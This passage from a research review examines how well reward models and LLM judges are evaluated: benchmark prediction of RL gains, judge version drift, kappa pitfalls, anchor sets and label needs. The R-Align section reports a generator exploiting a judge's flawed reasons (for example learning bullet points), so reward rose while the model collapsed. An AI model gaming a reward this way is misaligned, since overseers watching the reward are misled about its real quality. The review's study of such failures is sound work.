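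The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well than the results of choosing among 16 answers. Seventeen of the reward models were used to train Tulu 3 8B, whose average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. The benchmark helped to identify bad reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it all produced models that averaged around 60 on the tests. This difference makes sense because choosing among 16 answers stays close to the starting model (a KL divergence of about 1.8), while reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting model would hardly ever write.

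The similar results also held only if the reward model and the generator had the same origin. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often had top scores on the benchmark but failed to improve the Tulu generator, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used to train the generator. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own generator instead of downloading the reward model.

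Two judges with nearly identical benchmark scores can have opposite effects. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference | Right choice for a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 74.1% | 65.2% | 20.1% | kept improving |
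| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 36.7% | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no problem. Lai and colleagues suggest that a judge's reasons matter because a generator can exploit a bad one. For example, a judge may correctly prefer a kind answer to a cold one, but do so because the kind answer has bullet points. The benchmark counts this judgment as correct, but the generator learns to write bullet points. This account is plausible, but the comparison involves only two judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the generator, Qwen3-8B, which may have helped.

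Some newer benchmarks report more success. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that preferred substance to style on its hardest comparisons produced generators less biased towards style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that, for reward models meant to suit individual users, its scores correlate with training results much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores do.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy is the wrong measure of a reward model, because the harm an error does depends on the generator. Overrating a bad answer is harmful, but a wrong score matters little if the generator almost never writes the answer, or if the score is below the generator's current average, because training then discourages the answer anyway. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a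 mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the generator writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Training on these true rewards first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and the generator can then stay stuck there for a very long time. If the reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, training moves straight towards the best one.

Researchers tested the usual accuracy measure for reward models by training four small generators with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to simulate the true reward. Accuracy only weakly predicted how much true reward the generators gained, with a correlation that was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. The researchers then tried a measure that ignores a ranking error if every worse answer scores below the generator's current average. This measure usually predicted the gains better than accuracy did, but still not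 well.

They also tried giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the generator was likely to write. This should have helped if the main problem with benchmarks were that their answers come from other models, but it didn't help consistently. However, they calculated the weights from each generator as it was before training. A developer choosing a reward model can't know which answers the generator will write by the end of training.

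## Do newer judges keep pace, and are their scores comparable with the old ones?

Newer judges often grade old answers better than their predecessors did, though some upgrades bring no gain and a few make a judge much worse. Researchers have rarely tested whether judges improve fast enough to keep up with the models they grade. Scores from different judges are not directly comparable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that replacing an essay-grading judge with its successor could lower the average grade for the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000.

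### What keeping pace would require

Some argue that automated evaluators will keep pace because judges are language models too and will improve along with the generators. This requires a new judge to grade the new models at least as well as the old judge graded the old ones. A better result on old answers doesn't show that, because the new models' mistakes may be harder to catch. The invented figures below are true negative rates, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects.

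| | Wrong answers by old models | Wrong answers by new models |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 70% | 40% |
| New judge | 80% | 60% |

The new judge catches more mistakes in both columns, so a developer should switch to it. But grading has become less reliable, because the new judge catches 60% of the new models' mistakes, while the old judge caught 70% of the old models'. Testing both judges only on the old models' answers would show the improvement from 70% to 80% but not this decline.

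Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught far more of the wrong steps in strong models' proofs than the older Qwen2.5-72B did, which is some evidence for the second column. But it doesn't show whether newer judges do as well on strong models as older judges did on weaker ones. Most studies of judge replacement cover only the first column.

### Successive judges on the same answers

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 judge, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on four data sets. LLMBar has pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge, while PandaLM and Chatbot Arena record which of two answers people preferred. Judge's Verdict has answers to technical questions graded on three levels. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

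| Data set | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The largest Qwen3 judge beat the smallest on two data sets. On the other two it scored slightly lower, by margins that could be due to chance.

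Yang and colleagues also ran 18 tests comparing neighbouring judges and corrected for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain, on both LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases gave a robust gain, and the largest difference was 2.2 points.

That doesn't prove that the MiniMax releases were equally good judges. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 15% of the LLMBar items, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly four points between their scores. MiniMax also trained the series largely for work as agents, so there was no particular reason to expect each release to be a better judge than the last.

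The more accurate judges were less biased. When the researchers swapped the order of the two LLMBar answers, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax releases changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Verbosity bias, measured by adding harmless padding to an answer, was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. But the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, changed the most verdicts in its series, so a developer can't assume that the next version will be less biased.

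### Agreement beyond chance

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose people accept 80 of 100 answers, a judge also accepts 80, and the judge and the people give the same verdict on 84. If the judge had picked its 80 at random, it would agree with the people on 68% of answers on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

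Kappa can mislead when generators improve. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. When it grades a model that is right half the time, its kappa is 0.80. When it grades a model that is right 95% of the time, it still agrees with the labels on 90% of answers, but chance agreement rises from 50% to 82% and kappa falls to 0.43. A lower kappa on a stronger model therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge makes more errors, so researchers need to report the true positive and true negative rates as well.

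The kappas that Norman and colleagues report work out as follows when averaged by the year of the judge's release.

| Judges released in | Number of judges | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Newer judges did much better on JudgeBench, where labels mark the objectively correct answer, but hardly any better on MT-Bench, where they mark the answer people preferred. People often disagree about preferences, which may leave judges little room to improve on MT-Bench. The comparison is rough because each year's group mixes large and small models. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the newest judges' scores.

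A newer model from the same provider could be a better or worse judge. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but it fell from 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.37 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Much of this variation is because all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so tiny differences in kappa determined their ranks there. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

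Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Most of that gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people rated as equal and kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance explains only a small part of it. With the chance level of one third that they suggest, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, but its actual kappa was 0.51.

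The answers in all three benchmarks are older than the 2026 judges. Norman and colleagues recommend checks including kappa, swapped answer orders, repeated runs and at least two benchmarks, but not fresh labels on the newest models' answers.

### What an upgrade can lose

A new version of a judge can misgrade items that the old version graded correctly. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the results with human grades from 2019 and 2020. Newer versions were not consistently better.

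The effect of upgrading the judge could depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked directly for a grade, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of the 2019 items on which the judge matched the human grade from 55.8% to 35.6%. The same upgrade raised that share from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt had the judge check the passage against a list of questions.

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini correctly graded about 58% of all items across both years. GPT-5 Mini failed on nearly half of those, or 28.0% of all items. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but its accuracy figures fit only a share of all items.) Minor updates caused smaller losses, with a loss of 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

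### Same answers, different scores

A developer may have to change judges in the middle of a project. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose developers graded a March run with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By July they no longer had access to that judge, so they regraded the same run with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The score fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. The new judge was stricter. For example, it checked that a file existed instead of accepting the agent's claim to have made it.

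A hypothetical example shows how to separate such a change from a change in the model. Two judges grade the same 1,000 answers by model A.

| | New judge accepts | New judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge accepts | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Old judge rejects | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Model A's score falls from 80% to 75%, although its answers are the same. Now model B answers the same questions, and the new judge accepts 79% of its answers. Compared with A's old score of 80%, B looks one point worse. Because both judges graded A's answers, the developer can split the difference:

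79 − 80 = (75 − 80) + (79 − 75) = −5 + 4.

The change of judge took away five points, and by the new judge's standard B is four points better than A.

If the old judge is still available, it can grade B too. Suppose it accepts 82% of B's answers. B's lead is then two points according to the old judge and four according to the new one, so the judges differ in more than strictness. The developer needs ground-truth labels on both models' answers to tell which lead is more accurate. Labelling only the 90 answers by A on which the judges disagree would show which judge grades A more accurately, but it would miss every error they share.

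How much the choice of judge matters varies widely between benchmarks:

- On cybersecurity tasks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. No model's score moved by more than 0.22 points.
- In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research agents, a Qwen judge passed 88.0% of 9,874 items and a DeepSeek judge passed 82.1%. On a subset of the tasks, their rankings of seven models differed by a single swap of neighbours.
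- *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, replaced GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The nine models gained between 1.2 and 6.7 points. The top three kept their order, but subtracting the same amount from every model could still leave the gap between two of them wrong by more than five points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a simple correction can make old and new scores comparable. Successive versions of three open-weight judges scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher on average than Qwen 3.5 did. Subtracting a constant can largely correct such a shift, but it can't undo changes in how individual proposals rank.

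Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. No single adjustment can correct both differences, so the developer has to regrade the old proposals with the new judge. Regrading is reasonable because a retrained judge usually grades older models' answers nearly as well as its predecessor did.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, so a developer who read only the comments wouldn't have noticed the problem. A developer who checked only the average score would have missed it too, because the new judge would just have seemed more lenient.

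### Fixing the judge's version

Developers can avoid unannounced changes to a judge by using a dated version of it. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well agents rebuild scientific figures, used one dated version of GPT-5.4 to grade all 10,000 results three times. Averaging the three runs raised the judge's agreement with clear human preferences from 72.4% to 75.1%. Repeated grading reduces random error, but it can't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict.

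A provider can also withdraw a fixed version of a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the study's Portuguese essays but before it graded the English ones. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this risk.

A judge can become less accurate on new models even when its version is fixed. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, unchanged verifiers missed more mistakes as the generators got stronger. A developer who keeps an old judge so that scores stay comparable may therefore find that the scores no longer separate the newest models.

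### Regrading a fixed set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers that each new judge regrades. Sunkavalli tested this method on five version changes, using 977 Portuguese essays. Every change shifted the average grade by between 19 and 133 points. All 12 judges in the study had correlations with human grades between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations revealed little about such differences.

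Regrading 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to adjust each version, the false decline of 133 points disappeared on average, and a single adjustment was usually off by no more than 13 points. Grades for individual essays improved much less, with the typical error, averaged over the judges, falling from 191 points to 160.

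An anchor set can also show whether a falling score comes from the product or the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge repeatedly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers while it graded new ones. A change in the product can't affect the fixed answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, running an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each test added another chance of error.

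Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings before a new judge goes into use. A developer first checks whether the judge still gives different scores to different items, then whether it has changed their order, and finally whether only the average has moved. Their test of an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows that a small anchor set can understate how much stricter a new judge is. The new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the wider set of proposals. An adjustment based on the anchors reduced disagreements about which proposals passed from 33% to 19%, but the two judges were still not interchangeable.

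### What benchmark maintainers published in 2026

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes an index of model capabilities, announced that it had upgraded its grader models in a minor update. It reported that the upgrade raised scores slightly and left rankings largely the same.

In September, Artificial Analysis changed the tasks, their weights and the grading system in a single release. Each of these changes could affect a model's score, so a reader would need separate results for each one to tell their effects apart.

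The organisation behind Chatbot Arena also changed how it scores models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one of its measures had credited models for fixing their mistakes but not for getting things right the first time. This put the newest models at a disadvantage, because they needed fewer corrections. Arena recalculated earlier scores with the new method and published them, so readers can compare old and new models on the same scale.

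### Fresh labels for the newest models

Anchor sets can show that a judge has changed, but finding out whether it misses new models' mistakes requires fresh labels on those models' answers. Google DeepMind (2024) checked its judges against human raters when it launched FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to a source document. That check is weak evidence of how well the same judges would grade models released two years later.

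*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, compared GPT-5.6 as a judge with a panel of experts on 190 items. The judge agreed with the panel on 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.54, while pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.43. This is encouraging for a recent judge, although a panel's combined verdict is probably less noisy than one expert's, and so easier to match. A result from one point in time also can't show whether judges are keeping pace with the systems they grade.

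Developers need separate labels for each generator, because a judge's error rates can differ greatly between them, as Fiedler found. Measuring the true negative rate also takes more labels as generators improve, because wrong answers become rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about 10 wrong ones. If the judge rejects 6 of those 10, its true negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Estimating it to within about 10 points either way would take roughly 100 wrong answers, and so about 2,000 labels. A developer could find wrong answers faster by choosing questions the model often fails, but the judge's error rate on those questions may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.
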